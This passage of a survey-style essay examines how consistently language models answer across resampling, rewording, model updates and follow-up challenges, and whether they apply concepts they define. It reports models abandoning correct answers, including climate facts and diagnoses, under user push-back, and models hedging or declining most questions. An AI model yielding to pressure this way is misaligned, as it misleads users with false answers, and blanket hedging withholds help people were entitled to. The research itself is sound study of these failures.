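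The researchers collected at least 30 answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen 3 family, on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. On the exam questions, each answer followed a different set of worked examples, so the variance there includes some effect of context as well as sampling. The longer the models reasoned, the larger the share of their errors that was random. Because harder questions might lead to longer reasoning, they also split the answers to each question at the median length. The longer half had a clearly higher share of random error, though it was about as accurate as the shorter half.

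Faghih and colleagues found that written reasoning made Qwen 3 models more consistent, which seems to conflict with this result. But they compared reasoning switched on with reasoning switched off, while Hägele and colleagues compared long and short reasoning on the same question. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger allowance for reasoning, the random share fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. An unusually long chain of reasoning may therefore be a sign that the model has gone wrong on that attempt, rather than the cause.

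In the study's tests of the Qwen 3 family, the random share of error on easy questions fell as the models got larger. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Extra size reduced bias faster than it reduced variance on hard questions, so the random share could rise even when a larger model's answers varied less. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 60 and a variance of 40, and a large one has 10 and 20. The large model has half the variance, but its total error is 30 instead of 100, so the random share is 67% instead of 40%.

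The distinction also shows when combining repeated answers helps. With o4-mini, averaging reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers but did not change the bias. Averaging would correct the errors of the model that alternates between 90 and 110, but not those of the model that always answers 110.

### When the provider changes the model

These tests assume that the model's weights stay the same between askings, but a provider can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. Chen, Zaharia and Zou, in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, close to chance, while GPT-3.5 became much better at the same task. Variation between repeated askings is unlikely to explain changes this large. When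 the researchers asked the same version again, it disagreed with itself only 2.8% and 7.0% of the time, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

Developers can often avoid such surprises by requesting a specific dated version. Johnson and Gaissmaier (2026), in *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models’ Responses to Preventive Care Queries*, compared models' advice with 142 official US recommendations on matters such as cancer screening, first in 2025 and again in 2026. Three model versions appeared in both rounds, and their scores barely moved:

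| Model version | Agreement in 2025 | Agreement in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59.4% | 60.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.6% | 50.4% |

The table shows no sign that an unchanged model drifts with age, though steady totals can hide changes on individual questions. But the best score in the study rose from 66.9% (a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 87.8% (Claude Opus 4.8). A patient who asked the best available model in each year could therefore have received different advice, and the second answer would more often have matched the guidelines.

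Much of the gap in 2025 seems to have come from hedging rather than ignorance. A model used as a grader classified 98% of the 2025 responses as equivocal or as sending the user elsewhere for more information, compared with 85% in 2026. The researchers also asked for a letter grade on the official scale instead of advice. The best model matched 85.9% of the grades in 2025, and the best in 2026 matched 94.4%. So a new version's advice can change a great deal while its knowledge of the subject changes less.

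A change in behaviour is harder to interpret when the model version is uncertain. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also describes how Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The provider can point that name at an updated model without telling anyone.

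*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reported a similar puzzle with newer models. The researchers gave models 30 engineering problems with flaws that made them unsolvable. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of them in three runs, but only 12 in a later one. The counts for two other Claude models hardly changed over the same period, from 7 to 9 for Opus 4.8 and from 28 to 27 for Sonnet 5.5. The researchers couldn't tell whether Anthropic had altered the model it was serving or whether the first three runs were too few to show how much Opus 5 varies.

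### How a paraphrase can spoil the test

To test whether models answer reworded questions consistently, Faghih and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini paraphrase the questions, telling it to vary the structure or tone. They discarded any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether each remaining paraphrase asked for exactly the same information, and a separate program checked that each version logically implied the other. Human reviewers examined about 1,250 pairs and agreed that 92% to 98% of them matched in meaning, depending on the benchmark.

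Even a few faulty paraphrases can make a model look much less consistent than it is. Suppose 5% of paraphrases change the correct answer. A model that is always right would then appear inconsistent on 5% of the pairs. If researchers write ten paraphrases per question and call the question inconsistent when any answer differs, the same model would appear inconsistent on about 40% of questions (1 − 0.95¹⁰, assuming the faults are independent).

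Faghih and colleagues report a count of this kind, which reaches 47.6% for the smallest Qwen 3 model on school mathematics. Their *mismatch rate* compares the grade for the original wording with the most common grade across all wordings. It is less sensitive to bad paraphrases, because a single one will seldom change the most common grade. The strict checks can also make models look more consistent than they would be in use, because real users write messier questions than any paraphrase that would pass the checks.

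Besides TruthfulQA, the study used SimpleQA, which has questions about obscure facts, and two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (school level) and MATH-500 (harder). The table gives the mismatch rates for eight of the 13 models.

| Model | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 9.1% | 21.9% | 17.7% | 23.3% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 21.8% | 23.1% | 11.4% | 11.9% |
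| Qwen 3 8B | 16.3% | 15.7% | 4.8% | 8.4% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 15.0% | 13.7% | 4.1% | 6.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.8% | 17.5% | 6.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 21.8% | 16.5% | 12.7% | 17.2% |
| GPT-4o | 19.1% | 16.4% | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.9% | 9.1% | 3.1% | 4.9% |

Only the two smallest Qwen 3 models had rates above 23%. Larger and newer models changed their answers less often, especially in mathematics, where a model can work out the answer instead of recalling it. The lowest figure in the table is misleading because Qwen 2.5 7B declined to answer 97% of the questions in a subset of SimpleQA. It was consistent because it gave almost every question the same response, like the doctor who rates every patient 50.

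Some models also scored up to 30 percentage points higher when credited for answering any wording of a question correctly than when tested on the original wording alone. The researchers take this as evidence that the models have knowledge they can't reliably retrieve. That is plausible, but lucky guesses inflate the figure. A model with a 10% chance of guessing right on each of ten wordings will be right at least once 65% of the time.

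### Are larger models steadier?

de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, reached a different conclusion about size. They rewrote 19 science and mathematics problems in several ways, such as reordering the facts, adding explanation or setting the problem in a business. They then measured how much each change altered the similarity between a model's solution and a reference solution, and counted a response as stable if its score moved by less than 0.05. Qwen3-30B was stable on 79.6% of responses and the much larger Qwen3-235B on 69.7%. From this and other comparisons, they concluded that size does not predict steadiness.

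The evidence for an inverse relationship between model size and stability is weak. The two Qwen models differ by about 15 responses out of 152 (19 problems in eight versions each). Each model answered each version only once, at temperature 0.7, so some of the gap may be sampling noise. In the other two families with more than one size, the larger model was stable more often. The share of stable responses rose from 50.7% to 67.1% between Hermes 4 70B and 405B, and from 27.0% to 64.5% between gpt-oss 20B and 120B. However, the average size of the change was smaller for Hermes 4 70B than for 405B.

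The scoring also measures how similar the texts are, so a solution could reach a different number and still count as stable if most of its wording stayed the same. One of the eight versions added a contrast with another scenario or a common misconception, and it lowered the scores of all seven models, but the researchers don't regard it as strictly preserving the meaning. Faghih and colleagues, who graded the answers rather than the similarity of their wording and used far more questions, found that consistency generally improved with size across six Qwen 3 models. Their evidence is stronger, although their largest Qwen model had only 32 billion weights.

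### Patients' hopes and fears in the question

People rarely ask about a treatment in neutral terms. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models summaries of clinical trials and asked about the treatment with a positive or negative question, such as "Does X work for Y?" or "Does X not work for Y?" Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then judged which way each response said the evidence pointed. Both questions came with the same summaries, so the conclusions should have matched.

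Pairs of responses to opposite framings agreed 72.0% of the time. When the researchers asked each model the positive question twice in identical words, the responses agreed only 76.2% of the time. About 24 of the 28 percentage points of disagreement were therefore present without any rewording. The framing effect was statistically clear and appeared in all eight models, but it was much smaller than the variation from asking the same question again.

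The averages cover GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three models of 8 billion weights or fewer, so they don't measure the strongest models alone. Mistakes by the judging model would also add to the disagreement in both conditions. Some of the framings changed the question as well as its tone. A careful doctor might cite different trials when asked whether studies show that a treatment is good for a condition than when asked whether they show that it is harmful. Technical and plain language made no detectable difference, with agreement on repeated questions at 76.1% for technical language and 75.5% for plain. A patient who writes "womb cancer" instead of the clinical term may therefore get answers that are about as consistent when the model is given the evidence.

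Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, found that many models said yes to yes-or-no questions more often when the wording invited agreement. Replacing a word with its opposite made answers particularly inconsistent. If "Is it safe?" becomes "Is it dangerous?", a model that said yes must switch to no to stay consistent, and a tendency to say yes makes that switch less likely. Some of these tendencies existed before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and that training didn't fully remove them.

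### Do the reasons vary more than the verdicts?

A model can give the same recommendation twice for different reasons. Siebers and Frantz (2026), in *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants*, offer some evidence that the reasons are less stable. In eight separate conversations, they had a DeepSeek model fill in a 44-question form about how a published simulation study had used its data. They compared the responses using cosine similarity, which here estimates how much the content of two texts overlaps, with 1 as the closest match. The average similarity was 0.750 for questions about what the study had done and 0.551 for questions about why.

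This evidence comes from one model reading one paper, which is a narrow base for a general claim. The "what" and "why" questions were also separate items on the form, so the comparison doesn't match a verdict with the reasons for it. Published papers often leave their reasons unstated, and a model's answers can vary more when it has to infer them. Cosine similarity is also a crude measure here, because compatible explanations can use different material and contradictory ones can differ by a single "not". In the study by Yun and colleagues, changing the framing lowered the similarity of paired responses by only 0.01 to 0.03, even though the responses' conclusions disagreed noticeably more often.

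The legal study comes closer to answering the question, because the expert read the reasons alongside the verdicts. When a model's verdict changed, its reasons changed too. In the free-speech case, the models upheld the restriction when they found the legal test met and struck it down when they didn't. But the expert examined only pairs with opposite verdicts, so the study can't show how often the reasons change while the verdict stays the same. Those cases would be more informative about the domain model, because a verdict that stays the same however its supporting reasons change may not depend on any of them.

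### The newest models

The best models are becoming more consistent, at least when they choose between two options. In the hospital cases from early 2025, the five general-purpose systems departed from their own majority recommendation in 18 of 100 sessions. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 3% of the time on the clinical dilemmas of Chandak and colleagues in 2026. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the cases were different, but both sets were written to have two defensible answers.

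Other results from late 2026 are similar, with large differences between models. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) had models predict how particular people would answer survey questions, ten times each at a temperature of 0.2. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.97 and 0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on both surveys, but 0.60 and 0.77 for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. Consistency also varies between models that grade other models' work. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), Fleiss' kappa across three runs was 0.92 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.76 for GPT-5.

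Open-ended answers also appear fairly steady in their general meaning. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) asked the two models questions about H5N1 bird flu 30 times each and in five rewordings, and found that the answers were highly similar in both cases. On 13 of 15 questions, GPT-5's answers were more similar across rewordings than across identical repeats, so there was little sign that rewording made them less consistent.

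Models become inconsistent again when they have more options and harder judgments to make. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) asked models to choose a course of action in simulated international crises, giving each prompt five times. All five answers matched on 72% of prompts for the Gemini model, 47% for the Claude and GPT models, and 43% across all eight models tested. Some disagreement is expected when several actions are similar, but on 11% of prompts a model recommended both no escalation and a nuclear option at least once each. The rate was 6% for Claude and 8% for both Gemini and GPT.

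Wording can still matter a lot to frontier models when it moves a problem into another field. *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (2026) presented the same logical puzzle in formal terms and in the language of biology. The best solution satisfied 23 of 24 constraints. Claude Opus 4.8 found it every time in the formal version, but in only 38 of 48 attempts (79%) with neutral biological wording. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 92% to 69% (33 of 48). GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra were weaker on the formal version, at 73% each, but the GPT models as a group lost less with scientific wording. The Claude models could solve the puzzle in formal terms, so their failures in biological language came from how they read the problem rather than from a lack of the necessary logic.

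## Does its position survive follow-up questions and disagreement?

Tests that repeat or reword a question usually start a new conversation each time, so the model has no record of its earlier answer. When a user replies "Are you sure?", the first answer and the objection are both in the context window. A model could therefore give the same answer in twenty separate conversations and still drop it as soon as someone objects.

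Whether dropping a position is a fault depends on the reason. Suppose the physician has told the man with the swollen calf to see someone today. If he replies that he tore a muscle in that leg just before the flight, she has new evidence and should think a clot somewhat less likely. If he asks her to reread his message and she finds that she misread it, correcting her answer brings it back into line with what she already knew. But if he says only that he thinks she is wrong and would rather stay at home, and she changes her advice, she is giving way to pressure, and only that kind of change counts against her having a stable domain model.

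Pressure can also be evidence, because people say "you're wrong" more often when it is true. Suppose a doctor is 90% sure of a diagnosis, or odds of 9 to 1. A colleague objects to 80% of her wrong diagnoses and 20% of her right ones, so an objection is four times as likely when she is wrong. Her odds should fall to 9 to 4, or about 69%, so she should be less confident but keep the diagnosis. If the colleague objects to every diagnosis, the objection carries no information. Repeating the same objection adds nothing, whether or not the colleague is selective. A model can't detect that a tester objects to every answer, so a reversal at the first objection may be reasonable if its confidence was low, but a reversal at the ninth repetition of the same sentence is much harder to defend.

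### Nine rounds of "Are you sure?"

The FlipFlop experiment (2023) established the basic form of this test, in which a model answers a question, the researcher challenges it with a message such as "Are you sure?", and the model confirms or changes its answer. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) repeated the challenge for nine turns. They gave multiple-choice questions to two small, older models at temperature 0, then sent "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong" each turn, with no new information about the problem. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o, they sent five challenges, each with a reworded version of the question, and had the models reason in writing.

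The table gives accuracy on the first turn and the lowest accuracy afterwards. MathQA contains mathematical word problems, and MMLU covers 57 academic subjects.

| Model and questions | "Think again" | "Are you sure?" | "You are wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, MathQA | 30.3% → 24.6% | 31.6% → 26.8% | 31.5% → 19.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, MathQA | 40.7% → 30.1% | 41.4% → 36.4% | 41.0% → 29.1% |
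| Claude 3.5 Haiku, MathQA | 81.6% → 72.5% | 81.2% → 71.5% | 80.4% → 50.0% |
| GPT-4o, MMLU | 88.6% → 86.1% | 88.8% → 86.3% | 89.5% → 84.1% |

Using the lowest accuracy exaggerates the drops a little, because accuracy fluctuated from turn to turn. But the challenges clearly had an effect. When the researchers repeated 500 of the questions to Gemini 1.5 Flash without any challenge, its accuracy moved by at most 2.8 points.

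GPT-4.1-nano's results are the least informative because its initial accuracy was not far above the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Many of its right answers were probably lucky guesses, so abandoning them doesn't show that it gave up something it knew. Claude 3.5 Haiku's fall from 80.4% to 50.0% is more serious because it had solved most of these problems correctly before the user contradicted it. GPT-4o held up much better, but it was tested on different questions, so the table doesn't show whether it is steadier than Claude 3.5 Haiku.

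### Where repeated questioning leads

Under repeated questioning, some right answers turn wrong and some wrong answers turn right. He and colleagues describe this with a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each change depends only on the current state. Let *a* be the probability that a right answer turns wrong in one turn, and *b* the probability that a wrong answer turns right. If a share *x* of the answers is right now, the share after the next turn will be:

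next share = (1 − a)x + b(1 − x)

Accuracy stops moving when the losses, *ax*, equal the gains, *b*(1 − *x*). Solving for *x* gives:

long-run accuracy = b / (a + b)

With *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.15, long-run accuracy is 0.15 / 0.20, or 75%. Starting accuracy doesn't affect this result, because each turn closes a fifth of the remaining gap to 75%.

| Follow-ups | Starting at 90% | Starting at 60% |
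|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.0% | 63.0% |
| 2 | 84.6% | 65.4% |
| 5 | 79.9% | 70.1% |
| 9 | 77.0% | 73.0% |

Individual answers keep changing even after accuracy settles at 75%. In each turn, 3.75% of all answers go from right to wrong and another 3.75% go from wrong to right, so the grade changes on 7.5% of questions.

The formula also explains why questioning can appear to help. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-4.1-nano started at about 10% and gained roughly two points over later turns. A model that picked at random from five options each turn would drift up towards 20% without learning anything. A rise in accuracy after "Are you sure?" is therefore weak evidence that the model found mistakes on review.

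To test the method, He and colleagues estimated the two probabilities from 80% of the questions and predicted accuracy on the rest. After nine rounds of "Think again" on MathQA, the prediction was off by 0.38 points for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.76 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The calculated long-run accuracy averaged 6.6 points below first-turn accuracy for GPT-4.1-nano and 12 points below for Gemini.

These long-run figures are less reliable than the measured declines. For Gemini 1.5 Flash under "Are you sure?", the formula gives a long-run accuracy of 25.8%, but measured accuracy never fell below 36.4% in ten turns. The formula assumes that a model is equally likely to abandon any correct answer. In practice, a model may never give up some answers and waver constantly on others, in which case its accuracy could level off well above the calculated figure.

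The researchers also trained a linear probe, a simple function that reads a network's internal activity, to predict whether a small open model, Gemma 3 4B, would change its answer on the next turn. The activity helped with the prediction, so before the next challenge arrives, the model's state seems to contain some information about how likely it is to keep its answer.

### Established facts under sustained disagreement

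Unlike mathematical problems, the main findings of climate science leave very little room for honest doubt. UNESCO and University College London presented a report on how well models handle these findings at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the researchers challenged answers that 15 models had got right, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise, and finally by fabricating evidence. Every model gave way, and some even came to deny that climate change is driven mainly by carbon dioxide.

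Das (2026), in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*, reports that models' accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points after users pushed back. Lack of knowledge can't explain most of this drop. Heath (2026), in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*, reports that models explained established facts correctly 88% to 96% of the time, depending on the test.

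About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement. If a third of the answers changed, the first objection overturned roughly a quarter of all answers. In an interview with UN News, Leona Verdadero, UNESCO's lead author, seemed to say that models reverse their answers in eight out of ten cases when a user pushes back, but accuracy fell far too little for that to be true.

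The timing of the changes also helps to separate the effect of pressure from that of evidence. Someone who changes their mind because of a fabricated study may be reasoning sensibly from a false premise, but this can explain at most the two in ten changes that came after the first disagreement. The models also had trouble weighing real evidence. Given a scientific claim and a relevant finding, the best models could tell whether the finding counted for or against the claim only 71% to 77% of the time.

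The press accounts don't name the 15 models, so it is unclear how many were current. The University of Arizona's *Study*, a news release about research in *Scientific Reports*, names seven models, all of them old: DeepSeek-R1, Llama-3-70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5. In conversations containing repeated false statements, GPT-3.5 was the most likely to affirm them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. Some models alternately accepted and rejected the same false statement, which the researchers called "reverberation". The Markov chain would produce this pattern on a single question, and the pattern is hard to reconcile with a settled view of the facts.

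In the Arizona results, DeepSeek-R1 ranked as the most persuadable model, but mostly because it gave sarcastic answers that the researchers couldn't interpret reliably. Four models corrected all their errors when given a second opportunity, but on true-or-false questions, a model that reversed its answer at every challenge would also correct all its errors. The result would be more informative with a count of the correct answers those models also abandoned.

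A model that gives way keeps its knowledge, since its weights haven't changed. It may have held the answer weakly, or held it firmly but been swayed by a tendency to agree with the user, which researchers call *sycophancy*. All seven models in the Arizona study were more susceptible on obscure topics, which suggests that weak knowledge plays a part. The climate results suggest that sycophancy does too, since most models explain those facts well. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research that attributes sycophancy partly to training on human feedback, which can teach a model to put pleasing the user ahead of accuracy.

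### A patient with one theory after another

Patients often respond to a diagnosis by suggesting a different one. Guo and colleagues simulated this with 17 models, using two sets of medical exam questions, MedQA and MedMCQA, and cases from American Medical Association journals. Each conversation started with a choice between the right answer and one wrong answer. If the model chose correctly, the next turn introduced another wrong answer, and the model could keep its choice or switch. The test ended when the model switched or the wrong answers ran out.

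Every model did better on a single choice between two answers than when it saw all the options at once. But over a whole conversation, most models did worse than when they saw all the options at once, including 14 of the 17 on MedQA and the journal cases, and 16 of the 17 on MedMCQA. The average loss on MedQA was 16.4 percentage points.

Because one wrong switch ends the test, a model with a 95% chance of choosing correctly at each of four turns will finish with the right answer only 81% of the time (0.95⁴). Since the researchers ran the models at temperatures of 0.7 or 1.0, some of the switches may reflect random sampling rather than the influence of the suggestion.

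In another version, the researchers removed the right answer, so the model should have kept choosing "none of the above" as one wrong diagnosis followed another. The average loss on MedQA doubled to 32.4 points. The contrast was clearest in GPT-5.2, the newest model, which the researchers used in January 2026. On the journal cases, it lost only 2.3 points when it had to keep a right answer, but 29.5 when it had to keep "none of the above".

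A doctor who has ruled out one diagnosis should be much more willing to accept the right one than another wrong one. To test whether models behave this way, researchers waited until a model had chosen "none of the above" over one wrong answer, then offered it either the right answer or a second wrong one. Models accepted right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate, up to 50%, which the researchers call *blind switching*. This version of the test measures whether a model can move from no answer to the right one, which is easier than giving up a wrong answer it has already defended.

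The format may explain part of this result. Exam questions nearly always include the right answer among the options, so a model that has learned from exams may treat any new suggestion as a likely answer. That would be sensible in an exam, but it would be dangerous in a clinic, where every theory a patient suggests can be wrong.

### Counter-evidence and a bare instruction to doubt

To show that a model responds to evidence and not merely to being challenged, a test must supply each separately. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) ran such a test on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in *Unanimously Wrong*. They first sampled eight answers to each medical question and selected the questions on which all eight agreed. The MedQA dataset had 746 such questions, and the shared answer was wrong on 100 of them.

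The model then wrote search queries designed to find support for other answers. The researchers used those queries to retrieve documents, put them in the model's context window, and had it answer eight more times. They instructed it to play devil's advocate and allowed it to change its answer, but didn't require it to. They counted a change whenever the original answer no longer had a majority. Across three sets of questions, the model changed between 14.0% and 26.5% of its wrong answers but only 3.3% to 5.5% of its right ones.

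Control tests on MedQA showed that the documents were responsible:

| What the model received | Wrong answers overturned | Right answers overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Devil's-advocate instruction alone | 0% | 0% |
| Counter-evidence with a neutral instruction | 12.0% | 3.6% |

Irrelevant documents overturned only 1.0% of the wrong answers. Qwen3-8B therefore responded to the content of the documents, and responded more when its answer was wrong, as a system with some working knowledge of medicine should.

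Counter-evidence with a neutral instruction overturned a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. But there were 646 right answers and only 100 wrong ones, so it overturned about 23 right answers and 12 wrong ones. Adopting the new answers would therefore have lowered the system's accuracy. Wang and colleagues instead use a change of answer as a warning that a clinician should look at the question, which makes better use of the difference in rates.

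Most of Qwen3-8B's wrong answers also survived, perhaps because the model was too rigid or because the search found nothing that refuted them. Llama-3.1-8B had the opposite problem. It changed its wrong answers 54.2% of the time, but on some questions it also changed up to 28.3% of its right ones.

An instruction to doubt had no effect on Qwen3-8B, while "Are you sure?" lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The test design may explain the difference. Wang and colleagues tested only questions on which the model had already given the same answer eight times, and they counted majorities rather than single answers. Both choices leave out the wavering answers that a challenge is most likely to change.

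### Do the same arguments persuade models and people?

On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and mark any reply that changes their mind. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, collected 3,016 pairs of replies to the same post, one that had persuaded the poster and one that had not. Eight models played the part of the poster, read each reply separately, and judged whether it had changed their view.

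The models' agreement with the posters was only slightly better than chance. Cohen's kappa, the two-judge version of the statistic, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Half the replies had succeeded, so a coin toss would match the posters' verdicts 50% of the time, compared with about 59% for GPT-5.5.

Models with similar overall scores made very different mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about three-quarters of the replies that had failed to persuade the poster, while GLM-4.7 accepted about a quarter of them but also rejected around six in ten of the replies that had succeeded. GPT-5.5 tended to accept too many replies. When the researchers asked the models to act as outside observers and predict the poster's reaction instead, all eight became harder to persuade. Changing only the role a model plays could therefore change its prediction of whether an argument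 will work.

Longer replies and replies with links to sources were more successful with both people and models. But people were more often persuaded by replies that added material missing from the original post, while models favoured replies that stayed close to the post's vocabulary. Models also gave less weight to emotional appeals and more to signs of credibility than the posters did.

These results don't show that models are worse at weighing arguments. Confident language made a reply more persuasive to people but not to models, and an expert shouldn't be persuaded by confidence alone. Predicting one stranger's reaction is also difficult, and we can't tell how low 59% is without testing human readers on the same task. The models were acting out someone else's opinion, so the results tell us little about how readily they change their own answers.

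### An expert under the same questions

A competent physician who is asked "Are you sure?" would check her reasoning once and, if she found no mistake, explain why she was keeping her answer. If a patient said she was wrong, she would ask why he thought so. She would check each new diagnosis he suggested against the symptoms, and she would not consider the fourth more likely just because he had already suggested three others. She would change her mind if a test result contradicted her diagnosis.

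Real physicians don't always manage this. Wang and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which physicians who saw erroneous suggestions from a language model lost 14 percentage points of diagnostic accuracy, despite training in the use of AI. That trial tested how physicians responded to wrong advice from software rather than to objections from a patient, and none of the studies of models under questioning put human experts through the same conversations. The evidence therefore suggests that many models fall short of an ideal physician, but it doesn't show whether they do worse than ordinary physicians.

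There is also little evidence on recent models. The newest OpenAI models named in these studies, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, already have successors. GPT-5.2 lost only 2.3 points when defending right answers to the journal cases, which suggests that strong models can now resist wrong suggestions when they know the answer. But its losses on "none of the above" were much larger, suggesting that these models still have trouble maintaining that nobody has proposed the right answer yet.

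To compare models with experts, researchers would have to challenge both right and wrong answers, and supply good evidence in some conversations and none in others. If they challenged only right answers, an expert too proud to reconsider anything would look ideal.

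## Can a model use the concepts it explains correctly?

GPT-4o clearly and correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When asked to write in that scheme, it produced words that didn't rhyme, and when asked whether they rhymed, it said no. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that no person would give this combination of answers. If they are right, a correct explanation is much weaker evidence of a sound domain model when it comes from a language model than when it comes from a person.

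### Why exams work on people

An exam covers a tiny part of a subject, but we usually take a good score as evidence that the student knows the rest. Mancoridis and colleagues suggest that this inference works because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, rather than 5, 7 and 5, will make the same mistake when defining a haiku and when writing one, so a single question can expose it.

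In the paper's formal version, an *interpretation* of a concept is a rule that marks every relevant definition or example as valid or invalid. Only one interpretation is correct, and people hold only a few of the possible wrong ones. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions that nobody with one of those human misunderstandings would answer without a mistake. A person who answers them all correctly must therefore have the correct interpretation.

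This conclusion follows for a model only if it can misunderstand concepts in just the ways people can. If a model can misunderstand haiku in a way no person would, it may answer the keystone correctly and still get the concept wrong. The paper calls this *Potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages with nothing behind their facades. A model that gets 95% on a sample of exam questions should still do about as well on other questions of the same type, but the score can't show that it will use the concepts correctly elsewhere.

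### How to calculate the Potemkin rate

The researchers tested seven models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL. They chose 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and psychological bias, and used a correct definition as the keystone. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time.

The *Potemkin rate* measures how often a model makes mistakes when using concepts it has defined correctly. Suppose a model defines nine of ten concepts correctly. The researchers then ask it ten yes-or-no questions about each of those nine. If it gets 18 of the 90 questions wrong, its error rate is 20%. Guessing would get half of them wrong, so the researchers double the error rate to get a Potemkin rate of 0.40. A rate of 1 means the model does no better than chance.

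The models had to classify examples, generate new ones under set conditions, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept. The overall Potemkin rates were 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both generating and editing. Only the classification rate is doubled, so the models got about 28% of those questions wrong. The table gives the undoubled error rates, averaged across the seven models.

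| | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The models classified examples best in game theory and worst in psychological biases, but the order was reversed when they generated examples. A general inability to apply definitions wouldn't produce this reversal, so the particular tasks must matter too. A program checked the game-theory answers, and the conditions could be fiddly. One task called for a three-by-three payoff table with no repeated numbers and a set number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (those where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse). A model could understand Pareto optimality and still lose track of the numbers. Each model also generated only one example per concept, so its rate for generating game-theory examples depends on at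 most nine answers.

### Would people do better?

The study has no human baseline. A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that other people can give good examples of a concept they can't define. The post's author still doubts that people would fail as often as the models did. Mancoridis and colleagues reply that the tasks aren't too hard for people, but they support this with selected examples of mistakes rather than a test of human participants.

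The post also questions the psychological material, which came from Reddit posts by people asking whether they were overreacting. Three psychologists judged whether each Reddit post showed a given bias, and their majority view counted as the right answer. Experts can reasonably disagree about whether a stranger's complaint shows "naive cynicism", so some of the models' errors here may be defensible readings.

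A single correct definition may also be too easy a keystone. In a supplementary analysis, the researchers also required several correct classifications for a model to pass, then checked whether it answered all ten further questions correctly. Stricter keystones improved the results only modestly. But that standard is hard to meet, since a model with 90% accuracy on independent questions would get all ten right only 35% of the time.

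Formatting mistakes are a smaller problem, at least for classification, where the researchers excluded answers that weren't in the requested format. Random slips are harder to rule out. The models in the earlier tests often gave different answers to the same question, and a model that fails once at a task it usually does correctly may still understand the concept.

### Newer models and grid puzzles

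*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) adapted the design for newer models, replacing the 32 concepts with puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The usual test is to apply the rule to a new grid. In *PotARCin*, models also had to write the rule as a program, judge whether five other pairs followed it, invent a pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a result to a possible starting grid.

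| Model | Applied the rule to a new grid | Passed all five other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% |

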